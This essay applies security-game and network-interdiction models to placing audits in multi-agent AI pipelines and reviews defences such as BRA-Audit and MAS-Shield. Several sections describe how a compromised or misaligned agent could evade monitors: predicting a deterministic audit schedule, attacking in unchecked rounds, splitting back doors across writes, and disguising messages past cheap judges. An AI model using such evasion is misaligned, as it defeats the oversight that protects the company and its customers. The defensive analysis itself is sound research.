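Lowering the attacker's expected payoff to 2, the point at which the reader's summary would be as attractive as the other three messages, would take 1.97 checks, which is more than the budget allows. The algorithm therefore stops adding targets and divides the remaining 0.07 of a check among the first three messages so that they stay equally attractive. The attacker expects 3.87 from attacking any of those three and 2 from attacking the reader's summary.

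No other division does better against this attacker. To get below 3.87, the inspector would have to raise coverage on all three messages, but the budget is already used up. Moving coverage from one message to another makes the first more attractive to attack, and covering the reader's summary would waste budget because the attacker already has better options.

The simpler policies are worse. If the inspector always checks the coder, the attacker goes through the analyst and gains 6. Checking each message a quarter of the time gives the attacker an expected gain of 7.5, since the coder's write goes unchecked in three runs out of four. Checking messages in proportion to their value still gives an expected gain of 5.45.

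A second check per run would cut the attacker's expected payoff to 1.97. The reader's summary would then also be checked, in just under 2% of runs.

ORIGAMI also stops when some target reaches 100% coverage. Suppose checks find only half of the coder's back doors, so that an attack on a checked write is still worth 5 to the attacker. With two checks per run, the inspector covers the coder every time and the analyst one time in six, and the attacker expects 5 from either. The remaining 0.83 of a check has no use, because checking other agents doesn't make the coder a less attractive target, so the company needs a better check on the coder. In the model, a second check of the same message adds nothing, though a different reviewer might find what the first one missed.

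Computing time is not an obstacle. In 2009 the best general method ran out of memory on games with more than about 20 targets, while ORIGAMI solved games with 3,000 targets in seconds and one with a million targets and 10,000 checks in an hour and a half. For a restricted class of games with identical, fully protective checks, *Linear-Time Resource Allocation in Security Games with Identical Fully Protective Resources* (Lerma, Kreinovich and Kiekintveld, 2011) gives an algorithm whose running time grows in proportion to the number of targets.

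ORIGAMI only works if any check can go to any target. If the company's only check is a code scanner, the company cannot examine the analyst's records, and the attacker gets 6 however the scanner is used. Kiekintveld and colleagues handle such limits with a slower program, designed for air marshals who can only fly routes that start where they are.

### Deterring attacks on every message

So far, the attacker always attacks some message. If the attacker also loses L when caught, the formula from the previous section gives the coverage needed to make an attack on a message worth U unprofitable, which is U/(U + L) for a perfect check. To deter all attacks, the number of checks per run must be at least the sum of these coverages over all messages. With L = 10, the sum is 0.50 + 0.38 + 0.29 + 0.17, or 1.33 checks per run, and an attacker facing only one check still expects to gain 1.22. With L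 = 20, the sum is 0.82, so one check is enough to deter every attack. The sum equals one when L is about 15.3.

To deter an attack, the inspector must also assign some checks to the reader's summary, because an attacker who is deciding whether to attack at all will take a small gain if nobody guards it. The inspector could leave the summary unchecked when an attack was certain and the aim was only to limit the damage.

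### When the attacker wants something else

ORIGAMI uses only the attacker's payoffs. As long as coverage helps the inspector on every target, the inspector's losses do not affect the coverage vector, although they affect how much harm results.

Suppose the attacker mainly wants customer data and values the analyst's write at 10 and the coder's at 6, while the company's losses stay at 6 and 10. The algorithm now covers the analyst 61% of the time and the coder 35%. The attacker is again indifferent between three messages, but the company loses 2.32 on average from an attack through the analyst, 3.87 through the planner and 6.45 through the coder.

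Security-game theorists usually assume, as Maschler did, that an attacker who is indifferent between targets picks the one the defender prefers. They justify this by pointing out that the defender can make the attacker strictly prefer that target by covering it slightly less. If the company reduces the analyst's coverage by one percentage point, the attacker prefers the analyst and the company loses 2.38. But this works only if the company knows the attacker's values almost exactly. If the data are worth 9 to the attacker and not 10, the attacker switches to the coder or the planner, and the company loses 6.45 if the attack goes through the coder.

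The company could instead equalise its own losses, using the coverage from the first example. This attacker would then go through the analyst, and the company would lose 3.87. That is worse than 2.38, but it is the most that any attacker who strikes once can make the company lose on average, whatever that attacker wants. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) gives an example of the same conflict. Three targets appeal equally to the attacker but matter differently to the defender, who has one guard. Covering each target a third of the time minimises the attacker's payoff, but the defender gets its best guarantee by covering them 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11 of the time.

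Korzhyk and colleagues also prove that, under a mild condition, the defender does not need to know whether the attacker has observed the coverage, because the best coverage to commit to is also an equilibrium strategy when both sides move at once. The condition is that a guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of the group, which holds when each check examines one message. An attacker who has not seen the coverage, however, needs to know the defender's payoffs to work it out.

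### Estimating the values

Kiekintveld, Islam and Kreinovich (2013) report in *Security Games with Interval Uncertainty* that the models in practical use get their payoffs from experts, who find it hard to say exactly what a target is worth to a terrorist even when they can say which target is more attractive. The same problem arises in pipelines, but a company can experiment on a copy of its own system. It could insert a bad instruction from the planner, let the run continue and record what reaches the repository or the database. This would measure the harm to the company but not the attacker's gain, which also depends on how much work the attack takes.

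For the related problem of training data, Kim and colleagues suggest influence functions, which are statistical estimates of how much one training example changed a model. They also want payoffs to reflect the worst plausible outcomes rather than average error. For the software company, this would favour checking the coder's messages over the analyst's if the company can restore altered records from a backup but cannot remove a back door from its customers' machines.

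If an attacker gains nothing from a caught attack, the coverage depends only on the ratios between the four values, so doubling all of them doesn't change it. The company's experts therefore only have to judge relative harm, such as whether a bad write by the coder is twice as harmful as one by the analyst.

Errors in those ratios can shift coverage a lot, especially near the point where a message enters the attack set. The planner's instruction, worth 4, gets 3% coverage. It would get 14% if it were worth 5, and none if it were worth 3.75 or less.

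In this example, underestimates help the attacker more than overestimates do. Suppose the company assumes the planner's instruction is worth 4 when it is worth 8. With 3% coverage, the attacker gains 7.74 through the planner, whereas the right coverage would have limited the gain to 5.11. If the company instead assumes 8 when the truth is 4, it checks the planner too much and the coder and analyst too little, and the attacker gains 5.11 instead of 3.87. The first mistake adds 2.64 to the attacker's gain and the second adds 1.24. A company that cannot tell which figure is right can plan for 8, which limits the attacker's gain to 5.11 in either case.

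Kiekintveld, Islam and Kreinovich build this caution into a method in which the defender gives a range for each of the attacker's payoffs instead of a single number. For any coverage vector, each target has a lowest and a highest possible expected payoff for the attacker. The attacker can always get at least the largest of the lowest payoffs, so it won't attack a target whose highest payoff is below that, but it might attack any other. The defender chooses the coverage that gives the best worst-case result across the targets that might be attacked. To find it, the algorithm proposes a result and calculates the least total coverage that guarantees it. Each target needs either enough coverage that an attack on it would still leave the defender with at least the proposed result, or enough to ensure that the attacker prefers another target. If the defender has enough coverage available, the algorithm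 tries for a better result.

When the ranges are very wide, any message could be a target, so the method equalises the company's own losses across messages. An inspector that knows less about the attacker should therefore allocate its checks more according to the harm it would suffer itself.

The evidence for the method comes from simulated games with random payoffs. In 200 of them, planning for ranges slightly reduced the defender's payoff when the defender had guessed the attacker's values correctly, but it allowed guarantees against attackers whose values lay elsewhere in the ranges. In another set, the attacker's payoffs came from known probability distributions. Treating the average of each distribution as the exact payoff did poorly in every class of game, which suggests that putting one best guess per message into ORIGAMI is risky. The range method did best when all values within a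 range were equally likely. When the values followed a bell curve, a slower method that sampled thousands of possible attackers did slightly better.

### Several attacks in one run

A compromised agent or a group of outsiders may corrupt several messages in the same run. If the total harm is the sum of the harms from each message, the best coverage depends on the number of attacks.

| Bad messages per run | Coder | Analyst | Planner | Reader | Attacker's expected total |
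|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0 | 3.87 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0 | 7.74 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 10.80 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12.00 |

An attacker who corrupts all four messages cannot switch targets to avoid a check, so the inspector should stop the most harmful message. The best policy is then to always check the coder, though this is a poor policy against a single attack. Against three attacks, an inspector who kept the single-attack coverage would lose 11.61 instead of 10.80.

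This example is easy because it is zero-sum. Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr show in *Security Games with Multiple Attacker Resources* that when the two sides value targets differently, the best coverage to commit to can differ from the equilibrium coverage of the simultaneous game, so the inspector has to know whether the attacker is watching. The simultaneous game's equilibrium is still easy to compute, but finding the best commitment becomes NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly.

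Adding up harms is an assumption, and *Additive Security Games* (2022) studies the games in which it holds. Wang and Shroff (2017), in *Security Game with Non-additive Utilities and Multiple Attacker Resources*, object that it misses dependencies between targets in networks. For example, a forged instruction from the planner and a back door from the coder might each be harmless alone but do serious harm together, if the instruction makes the back door look like requested work. Catching either would then be enough to prevent the serious harm, and the table above would give the wrong coverage.

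Dividing inspection among several teams also causes trouble. If one team guards the repository and another the database, each team's coverage drives attackers towards the other's system. In *Robust Solutions for Multi-Defender Stackelberg Security Games*, Mutzari, Aumann and Kraus (2022) write that with earlier solutions for several defenders, a slight error about the attacker's payoffs could change the outcome dramatically. They prove that approximate equilibria without this weakness always exist, and report that these can also leave the defenders considerably better off.

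### Auditing a crowd of claimants

The "agents" in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) are people or firms making claims, not AI systems. The paper's example is a US welfare programme that pays only applicants with less than $2,000 in countable assets, where the agency cannot verify every application. The model is relevant to pipelines because it has many agents, each of whom can choose to cheat or be honest.

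Each applicant belongs to one of several types and reports a type, truthfully or not. A report of type k brings a payment, pay(k). The agency audits such reports with probability p(k), and an audit always exposes a false one, which then costs the applicant a penalty, pen(k), at least as large as the payment. A false report of type k therefore earns pay(k) − p(k) × pen(k) on average. To hold the gain from lying down to u, the agency needs

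p(k) = (pay(k) − u) / pen(k).

This is ORIGAMI's formula in different notation, because the payment is what a liar gains if undetected and the penalty is how much an audit reduces that gain.

Das and colleagues reverse the usual assumption about ties by supposing that, after the agency commits to its audit rates, the applicants settle on whichever equilibrium is worst for the agency. In one of their examples, half of the applicants are entitled to 1 and half to 2, a false claim to 2 carries a penalty of 4, and an audit costs 1. For an applicant entitled to 1, lying earns 2 − 4p at an audit rate of p and honesty earns 1, so the two are equal when p is 25%. Just above that rate, everyone is honest and the agency's payoff is close to 1.875. At exactly 25%, everyone may lie, and the payoff falls to 0.25. The agency can get arbitrarily close to 1.875 but never reach it, so, as Das and colleagues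 prove, no exactly optimal policy exists in this example.

An agency can sometimes do better by tolerating some lies than by deterring them all. The near-optimal policies audit most of the attractive claims just enough to leave one false claim slightly more profitable than the rest. Applicants who lie then all make that claim, so the agency can steer them to the one that harms it least. The algorithm tries every pairing of the lowest type that stays honest with the type that liars claim to be, and picks the best. Like the small reduction in the analyst's coverage above, this steering works only if the agency knows the payoffs well.

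These policies are non-adaptive, because the agency fixes its audit rates before any reports arrive. An adaptive agency sets them after seeing how many people have claimed each type, and can threaten to audit everyone if the totals look wrong. Das and colleagues prove that adapting brings no advantage when each audit has a fixed cost and penalties grow no faster than in proportion to payments. They also show that a higher penalty never hurts the agency. This result differs from the paradox of penalties because the inspector there chose its rate at the same time as the attacker. An agency that commits to its rates first can respond to a higher penalty by auditing less, with the same effect on applicants and at lower cost.

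If the agency does not know how common each type is, it can learn from repeated rounds. Das and colleagues give an algorithm whose average shortfall against the best fixed policy shrinks towards zero, even if the mix of applicants changes every round. The agency still must know the payments and penalties.

When the number of audits is fixed, each additional lie lowers the chance that any given lie is audited, a problem that doesn't arise when each audit has a fixed cost. Suppose 100 people apply under the payoffs above and the agency can make at most 25 audits. If everyone claims the higher payment, each claim faces an audit rate of 25% or less, which is too low to deter any of the liars. When the agency has too few audits to deter lying, the best it can do is use every audit on the highest claim. When it has enough, a search similar to the one for costly audits finds the optimal policy.

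Dilution is a risk in pipelines as well. If the coder makes five writes per run instead of one and each could carry a back door worth 10, a single check covers each write only 20% of the time, and the attacker's expected gain rises from 3.87 to 8. A compromised coder might therefore split its work into many small writes. Das and colleagues also consider an agency with a limited budget that wants to minimise the largest gain from lying. The solution equalises the gains as ORIGAMI does, but categories with more reports use up more of the budget.

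The experiments are simulations with invented payoffs. In games with three types, the best policy enforced honesty when most applicants belonged to the lowest type. When most belonged to the highest type, it let everyone claim the highest payment, because audits would have cost more than the few lies. Larger penalties led to fewer audits. In another simulation, Das and colleagues divided the same population into between 2 and 200 types. Adding types helped a lot at first and then hardly at all, which suggests, by analogy, that an inspector of messages may need only a moderate number of value classes.

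Das and colleagues leave open what happens with a limited number of agents or with audits that can be wrong, and both conditions apply to the software company. Their proofs assume so many applicants that one person's lie does not change the totals, but in a pipeline of five agents, a single compromised coder can change them considerably.

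## Placing checks along the routes a bad message can take

The coverage formulas above treat each message as a separate target. In the poisoned library attack, however, a bad summary becomes a bad instruction and then a bad write, so a check on any of the three could prevent the harm.

Removing the agent that started an attack may not end it. *INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls an agent "infected" if nobody controls it directly but an attacking agent has persuaded it to repeat false or harmful content. In the paper's experiment, attacks were more successful after three rounds when the defence dealt only with the attacking agents than when it also dealt with the infected ones. The difference was 11% for attacks on agents' memories and 30% for attacks through tools.

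Each step of an attack can also look nearly normal. In *SAIGuard*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked one agent in a group of six through a tool and compared the run with a clean one, representing the agents' states as vectors. No single agent's state changed by more than 3%, but the group's combined state changed by about 52%. These figures come from one pilot study and measure distance from normal behaviour, not damage.

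### The smallest cut

*Two-Person Zero-Sum Games for Network Interdiction* (Washburn and Wood, 1995) models drug smuggling through the rivers, roads and air routes of Latin America and the Caribbean. A smuggler chooses a route through a network, and an inspector sets up an inspection point on one link. The smuggler tries to minimize the chance of detection and the inspector tries to maximize it, so the game is zero-sum.

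In the software company's pipeline, the arrows are the links, and the smuggled goods are a bad message that changes form on the way. The attacker chooses which reader to deceive and whether to target the repository or the database. Suppose that in each run every arrow carries one message, the inspector can check one of these messages, and a check always catches a bad message.

A cut is a set of arrows that every route has to cross. The two arrows into the planner form a cut, the two arrows out of it form another, and the two final writes form a third. No single arrow is a cut, because the attacker can always find a route that avoids it. The smallest cut therefore has two arrows.

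If the inspector picks one of those two arrows at random, it catches the attacker at least half the time, whatever the route. The attacker can hold the inspector to that figure by choosing at random between two routes that share no arrow. One runs from the web reader through the planner and the coder to the repository, and the other from the mail reader through the planner and the analyst to the database. Any single check lies on at most one of them. A standard result in network theory, the max-flow min-cut theorem, guarantees that the number of such separate routes always equals the number of arrows in the smallest cut. The chance of catching the attacker with one perfect check is therefore

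1 / (number of arrows in the smallest cut).

With two checks per run, the inspector can cover the whole cut and catch every attack.

The company could also redesign the pipeline. If the coder and the analyst both hand their work to a release agent, which sends out one combined message, the smallest cut is 1 and a single check on that message covers every route. The combined message is longer and probably harder to check, and honest work has to wait for it. The redesign also fails if the coder keeps its old password for the repository, because it can still send work there directly, even if the pipeline diagram no longer shows that route.

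Washburn and Wood allow the detection rate to differ between arrows. An arrow with detection rate d counts as 1/d arrows, so arrows with weaker checks add more to the size of a cut. The inspector finds the cut with the smallest total and picks one of its arrows to check, with probability proportional to 1/d.

| Arrow | Detection rate | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Web reader to planner | 25% | 4 |
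| Mail reader to planner | 25% | 4 |
| Planner to coder | 50% | 2 |
| Planner to analyst | 50% | 2 |
| Coder to repository | 80% | 1.25 |
| Analyst to database | 40% | 2.5 |

The two final writes add up to 3.75 and the two instructions to 4. The best cut combines the coder's write with the planner's instruction to the analyst, for a total of 3.25. The inspector checks the coder's write in 38% of runs and the instruction in 62%, and catches the attacker 31% of the time on either route. The instruction is checked more often because that check is less reliable, and the attacker would otherwise prefer that route.

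The number of routes can grow exponentially with the size of a network, but Washburn and Wood show that network-flow methods find the best strategies without listing every route. Dahan, Amin and Jaillet (2018), in *Probability Distributions on Partially Ordered Sets and Network Interdiction Games*, extend the model to an inspector who can check any number of links at once, at a cost for each, and to routes that cost the attacker different amounts. The best strategy may then be to check several links on the same route, so no single cut describes it. Their method still finds an equilibrium in time that grows polynomially, not exponentially, with the size of the network. In a pipeline, route costs could represent the attacker's effort, for example if forging a convincing email takes more work than publishing a web page.

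All these models assume that the bad message takes one route, as a smuggler must, but text can be copied and sent along several. If the planner passes the poisoned advice to both the coder and the analyst, a check on either final write will reveal the attack, but the other write may already have gone through. To stop both, the company has to hold all the writes until the check is finished.

### When the attack starts inside

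An attacker who controls the coder can reach the repository along a single arrow, without going through the readers or the planner. An inspector who knew which agent was compromised could therefore check that arrow every time.

The inspector usually doesn't know where the attacker will start. If the attacker may start from any agent, a cut has to separate all five agents from the repository and the database, and only the two final writes do that. The smallest cut still has two arrows and the chance of catching the attacker is still one half, but the inspector can no longer choose where to check. Against an outsider, dividing one check evenly among all six arrows also gives a chance of one half, since every route uses three of them. The same policy catches a compromised coder only one time in six, and an inspector who checks only the planner's instructions never catches that coder.

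Each new permission for an agent at the end of the pipeline adds an arrow to the cut for an attacker who may start anywhere. Suppose the coder gains the right to change a live server as well as the repository. The agents now have three ways to cause harm directly, so the chance of catching this attacker falls to one third. The chance of catching an outsider stays at one half, because an outsider's routes still pass through one of the planner's two instructions.

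An attacker who controls the router could alter a message after it has passed a check. In that case, only a check where the repository or database accepts the message would count towards the cut.

### Sampling packets in computer networks

The closest older work concerns packets, the small units in which computer networks carry data. In *Detecting Network Intrusion via Sampling*, Kodialam and Lakshman (2003) model a game between a network operator and an intruder. The operator divides a total budget for examining packets among the network's links. The intruder chooses the path with the lowest chance of detection, or only the point of entry if the network always uses the shortest path. Kodialam and Lakshman derive optimal sampling schemes for this game.

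Examining a tenth of the packets takes more work on a busy link than on a quiet one, so a cut should be measured by its total traffic. By the same argument as before, an operator who can examine B packets should sample evenly across the cut with the least traffic. If that cut carries F packets, the operator catches a single bad packet with probability B/F.

This matters in a pipeline because agents send very different numbers of messages. Suppose that in one run the readers send 80 summaries, the planner sends 10 instructions, and the coder and the analyst make 40 writes. The inspector has five checks, and the attack consists of one bad message at each stage.

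| Where the inspector checks | Messages | Chance of catching an outsider | Chance of catching a compromised coder or analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 80 | 6% | 0% |
| Instructions | 10 | 50% | 0% |
| Final writes | 40 | 12.5% | 12.5% |

The planner's instructions are the obvious place to check if the company worries only about outsiders. If it also wants to guard against its own agents, it has to check the final writes, where the same budget provides a quarter as much protection against outsiders.

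Vaněk, Yin and colleagues (2012), in *Game-theoretic Resource Allocation for Malicious Packet Detection in Computer Networks*, added targets of different value and attackers who strike from several entry points at once. The defender sets a sampling rate at each inspection point, such as a firewall. The rates multiplied by the traffic may not exceed a budget, which limits the delay that inspections cause. The attacker knows the rates. A packet that passes points with rates x₁ and x₂ escapes both with probability

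(1 − x₁)(1 − x₂),

and so on for longer routes. If the attacker sends packets to one target from several entry points, the defender must catch all of them. The attacker pays a penalty for each packet caught, because the defender then blocks its source, and may also decide not to attack.

In their worked example, two targets are worth 2 and 6, the penalty is 1, and three inspection points handle 5, 3 and 5 units of traffic. The defender can inspect 6 units. In the published solution, the defender inspects 85.7% of traffic at the second point and 68.6% at the third, but none at the first, because the routes through it also pass the third. The attacker then sends one packet to the more valuable target and expects to gain 0.001, while the defender expects to lose 0.858. By the model's own formulas, rates of 86.0% and 68.4% would use the same budget and make every attack unprofitable, so the defender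 would lose nothing. Vaněk and colleagues acknowledge that their solver sometimes finds only a local optimum, which may be why it didn't find these rates. As with the announced checking rates above, a tiny margin above the threshold prevents a comparatively large loss.

Exact solutions quickly become impractical to compute. With five entry points and five targets, the attacker has 7,776 strategies, and the exact method needs a separate calculation for each. Vaněk and colleagues therefore wrote a faster algorithm, GRANDE. It starts with no inspections and works out the attacker's best response. It then slightly raises the sampling rate at the point where this reduces the defender's loss most per unit of budget, recalculates the attacker's best response, and repeats these steps until the budget runs out.

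GRANDE was tested on 50 computer-generated networks with two entry points and two targets. When it raised rates in steps of one percentage point, its average error was under 10% of the targets' total value. With steps of ten points, the results ranged from nearly optimal to useless. The largest network tested, with 2,000 inspection points, took about 50 hours. All the tests were simulations, without real traffic or intruders.

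The model assumes that an inspection always recognises a bad packet and that the attacker cannot influence the routing. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI agents, because a judge model often misses bad messages and a planner that reads poisoned text may change which agent gets the work. The formula for the chance of escaping several inspections also requires their outcomes to be independent. A judge model that catches half of all bad messages and checks the summary, the instruction and the code would catch 87.5% of attacks if its errors were independent, but only 50% if any trick that fooled it once fooled it every time.

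An intruder can also split an attack across several packets. *Game theoretic models for detecting network intrusions* (2008) analyses this case, as well as teams of intruders. A compromised coder could similarly spread a back door across several writes that each look harmless.

### Choosing audit points in a running system

*BRA-Audit* addresses the placement problem with real language models, but it doesn't model an attacker who responds. The method draws a dependency graph in which each point is an item the system has produced, such as a message, a tool's result or a piece of retrieved evidence. An arrow from one item to another means the second relied on the first. In each audit, a language model checks one item by reading it together with everything that led to it, back to the previous audit point on each branch.

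Each item's exposure weight is the number of rounds since the agent that produced it was last audited, multiplied by the number of items that depend on it, directly or indirectly, plus one for the item itself. The one is added before multiplying. A summary that feeds ten later messages and comes from an agent last audited many rounds ago therefore weighs much more than one that feeds two and comes from a recently audited agent.

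For every item in the graph, the scheduler then adds up the weights of all the unaudited material an auditor would have to read to verify that item. A summary that influences both an instruction and a piece of code counts toward both totals. An audit point stops this build-up because an auditor verifying later items can treat the audited one as trusted.

Finding the best set of audit points would mean comparing a huge number of combinations, so the scheduler is greedy. It picks the audit that reduces the grand total most, recalculates, and repeats until it has used its budget, which is a fixed share of the candidate items. It makes these choices before each round, using the graph from the previous round.

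On a single chain, the reduction from an audit is the total weight up to and including the audited item, multiplied by the number of items after it. In one such chain, the web reader's summary, the planner's instruction and the coder's code have weights of 3, 2 and 1, and each comes from an agent last audited in the previous round.

| Audit point | Weight up to this point | Items further down | Reduction |
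|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Instruction | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Code | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The scheduler audits the summary. The code scores zero because no later item depends on it, no matter how long the coder has gone unaudited. To make up for this, a separate rule has the scheduler always audit the agent that produces the final result in the last round.

If an audit finds a problem, the system blocks the flow of information from that part of the graph, discards the affected work, reruns it and repeats the audit. Frequent audits keep the amount of discarded work small. They also give the auditor shorter records to check, which helps because it may overlook an error in a very long one.

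### What the audits recovered

The experiments used three kinds of task. In AgentsNet, groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents solve coordination problems, such as choosing a leader, by talking to their neighbours in a network. BIG-Bench Hard is a set of reasoning questions, and the experiments used 150 of them. In Research, the agents develop research ideas together. In every attack, 20% of the agents had instructions to make the task fail. The table gives each method's score and average token count, in thousands.

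| | AgentsNet | BIG-Bench Hard | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.816 (26.7) | 0.920 (5.4) | 0.897 (23.0) |
| Attack, no defence | 0.441 (39.5) | 0.393 (6.8) | 0.377 (29.1) |
| BRA-Audit | 0.821 (54.5) | 0.860 (8.2) | 0.902 (38.5) |
| TrinityGuard | 0.763 (55.0) | 0.860 (8.3) | 0.808 (37.9) |
| PeerGuard | 0.836 (65.8) | 0.887 (10.1) | 0.908 (47.3) |
| Multi-Agent Debate | 0.866 (76.1) | 0.933 (13.8) | 0.925 (60.5) |

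TrinityGuard assigns its monitors in advance, PeerGuard has the agents inspect one another, and Multi-Agent Debate has them argue over several rounds. BRA-Audit restored almost all of the lost performance on two of the three tasks, but on AgentsNet it used about twice as many tokens as a clean run. Some defended systems under attack scored higher than undefended systems that weren't attacked. Debate in particular probably corrects ordinary mistakes too, so these scores don't measure only protection against attackers.

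The researchers also varied the share of items they audited. With 40% of items audited, they compared the greedy scheduler with random placement. They counted false alarms separately, on clean runs.

| Share audited | Score, BIG-Bench Hard | Score, Research | Clean runs with a false alarm, BIG-Bench Hard | Clean runs with a false alarm, Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.760 | 0.757 | 0% | 0% |
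| 40%, random placement | 0.820 | 0.821 | not reported | not reported |
| 40%, greedy placement | 0.860 | 0.902 | 4.7% | 6% |
| 60% | 0.873 | 0.906 | not reported | not reported |
| 100% | 0.893 | 0.897 | 12% | 16% |

More auditing reduces repeated work, which offsets some of the tokens the audits use. On BIG-Bench Hard, increasing auditing from 20% to 100% raised the tokens used for audits from 740 to 5,570 per run but cut those used for repeated work from 2,840 to 940. On Research, auditing everything scored slightly lower than auditing 60%. The difference is small enough to be noise, though the extra false alarms may have contributed.

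Random audits achieved most of the improvement that clever placement did, 91% on BIG-Bench Hard and 85% on Research, and used slightly fewer tokens. On BIG-Bench Hard, random audits raised the score from 0.393 to 0.820, and clever placement added another 0.040, or about six questions out of 150. On Research, random audits raised the score by 0.444, and clever placement added 0.081.

Dropping downstream reach from the weights lowered the score on AgentsNet from 0.821 to 0.793, and dropping the time since the last audit lowered it to 0.758. Ensuring that no agent goes long without an audit seems to matter more than finding the most influential one.

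### Auditing the best-connected agents

*MAS-Shield* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) selects agents to audit instead of messages. It scores each agent by adding up three standard measures of its place in the network. Degree counts the agent's direct connections, betweenness measures how often it lies on the shortest path between two others, and closeness measures how few steps separate it from the rest. The top 30% of agents are audited.

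Three small models, drawn at random from a pool, screen each audited message. If any of them flags it, a panel of stronger models decides by majority vote. If the message passes, the system also accepts the steps that led to it. If the message fails, the system traces the problem back through the agents that contributed to the message until it finds the source.

In the main experiments, one of six agents was malicious. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to common-sense questions for different network shapes.

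| Network | No defence | Random agents audited | Best-connected agents audited | All agents audited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 67.9 | 87.7 | 90.6 | 91.0 |
| Cycle | 65.4 | 87.2 | 87.6 | 87.4 |
| Complete | 68.8 | 90.1 | 90.1 | 90.4 |
| Star | 68.7 | 85.7 | 90.8 | 91.1 |
| Tree | 65.3 | 86.4 | 89.3 | 90.2 |

Choosing by position made almost no difference in the cycle and the complete network, where all agents have similar positions. It helped most in the star, where everything passes through one agent. As with BRA-Audit, random choice already recovered most of the lost accuracy. Without an attack, the whole defence added 13.9% to the running time, compared with 48.0% for a system in which several agents answer and vote.

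### An attacker who can work out the schedule

None of the malicious agents in these experiments had to evade an audit schedule. In BRA-Audit, the researchers chose which agents would be malicious and told them to insert false claims, misleading evidence or corrupted results. The paper reports no test in which these agents knew who would be audited next or could wait for a better moment to attack. Wang and colleagues allow in theory for compromised agents that coordinate over many rounds, but their attack prompts only tell the agent to argue for a wrong answer, distract others from their roles or spread prejudice, without mentioning the auditors or the network. The scores therefore measure how well the methods handle agents that misbehave regardless of the checks, which is closer to accident prevention than to an inspection game.

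A comparison in MAS-Shield illustrates how much an attacker's choice of target can matter. Wang and colleagues tested a simpler defence in which a single judge reviews the agents' work. When they compromised one of the six possible judges at random, the system answered 83% to 86% of the common-sense questions correctly. When they compromised the judge in use, accuracy fell to between 49% and 60%, lower than with no defence. A capable attacker would not choose at random, and much of the difference arises because a random choice misses the active judge five times out of six.

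BRA-Audit's scheduler is deterministic, so anyone who knows the graph and the audit records can work out which items it will audit. Suppose the chain of summary, instruction and code repeats every round, and an audit share of 40% allows one audit per round for the three items. In the first round the scheduler picks the summary, as calculated above. In the second, the planner has gone longer without an audit, so the instruction scores 7 against 6 for the summary. In the third, the summary wins by 12 to 8. The scheduler then keeps alternating between the two and does not pick the code until the last round.

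An outsider who poisons a summary gains nothing from this pattern, because auditing an instruction also covers the summary behind it. However, a compromised planner can behave well in even rounds and send its bad instruction in an odd one, and a compromised coder can write its back door in any round but the last. If the scheduler instead picked one of the three items at random to audit each round, it would examine the code with probability 1/3 and the instruction with probability 2/3, because auditing the code also covers the instruction behind it.

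The last-round rule protects benchmark tasks well, because only the final answer counts and the system can still correct it. It protects less when agents take actions along the way that cannot be undone. Barbi, Yoran and Geva (2025) ran into this limit with honest errors in *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration*. They monitored agents' output for signs of uncertainty and restarted the conversation when failure looked likely, which improved success by up to 17.4% in a detective game and up to 20% in a game about sharing fish stocks. They could restart the whole detective game, but in the fishing game they could only repeat the last discussion, because the agents had already taken the fish. A rollback also cannot recall customer data that an analyst has already emailed to a stranger.

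MAS-Shield chooses its small screening models at random, but not the agents they screen. In the software company's pipeline, the planner is connected to all four other agents and ranks first on every measure. Thirty per cent of five agents is one or two, so the system would always check the planner and perhaps the same one other agent. An attacker who knew the rule would take over an agent that isn't checked.

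How realistic such an attacker is depends on where the attack starts. Someone who plants text on a web page sees neither the graph nor the audit records. A compromised agent sees the messages it receives and might infer that an audit has just taken place when the system makes it repeat its work. A misaligned model could have learned a published scheduling rule from its training data and could guess its own position from its instructions.

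In the path game, if the smallest cut has two arrows and the inspector has one check, always checking the same arrow never catches an attacker who knows this, while choosing between the two at random catches the same attacker half the time. *On the power of randomization in network interdiction* (2013) also compares fixed and random choices, for an inspector who removes links from a network. GRANDE and BRA-Audit both take greedy steps, but only GRANDE recalculates the attacker's best response before each one.

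Fully random placement would give up the gains that the greedy schedule made against attackers that did not respond to it. A less drastic change would be to make each item's chance of an audit proportional to its exposure score, and to give every final write a minimum chance in every round. Neither paper tests such a mixture, or tests any schedule against agents that try to avoid it.

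## How closely to check: quick screens, deep reviews and false alarms

The inspector also has to decide how closely to read the messages it picks, from a quick screen by a cheap judge model to a full review. The chance of catching a bad message is coverage times detection rate, so checking 20% of messages and recognising half of the bad ones among them gives the same chance as checking 10% perfectly.

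### Many quick checks or a few deep ones

Suppose a run has 1,000 messages. A quick check takes 1 unit of effort and catches 30% of the bad messages it examines, while a deep check takes 10 units and catches 90%. The table shows the chance of catching any one bad message.

| Budget | Quick checks only | Deep checks only | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 15% | 4.5% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 30% | 9% | 30% |
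| 2,000 | 30% | 18% | 37% |
| 5,000 | 30% | 45% | 57% |
| 10,000 | 30% | 90% | 90% |

Quick checks catch more than three times as many bad messages as deep ones for the same money, so a small budget should go entirely on quick checks. Repeating a quick check on the same message adds nothing, so once every message has had one, the inspector can use any remaining money to replace quick checks with deep ones, at an extra cost of 9 each. With a budget of 5,000, the inspector can do deep checks on 444 messages and quick checks on the other 556.

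Quick checks also deter attacks with a smaller budget. In the earlier example, where the attacker loses nine times as much from being caught as it gains from a success, deterrence required a 10% chance of catching each bad message. Quick checks reach that level with a budget of 333, compared with 1,111 for deep checks.

The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that a quick check catches 30% of bad messages however the attacker behaves. A check that averages 30% may catch most crude attacks and hardly any careful ones, and an attacker who knows this will send carefully disguised messages.

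### Gross, partial and bias defects

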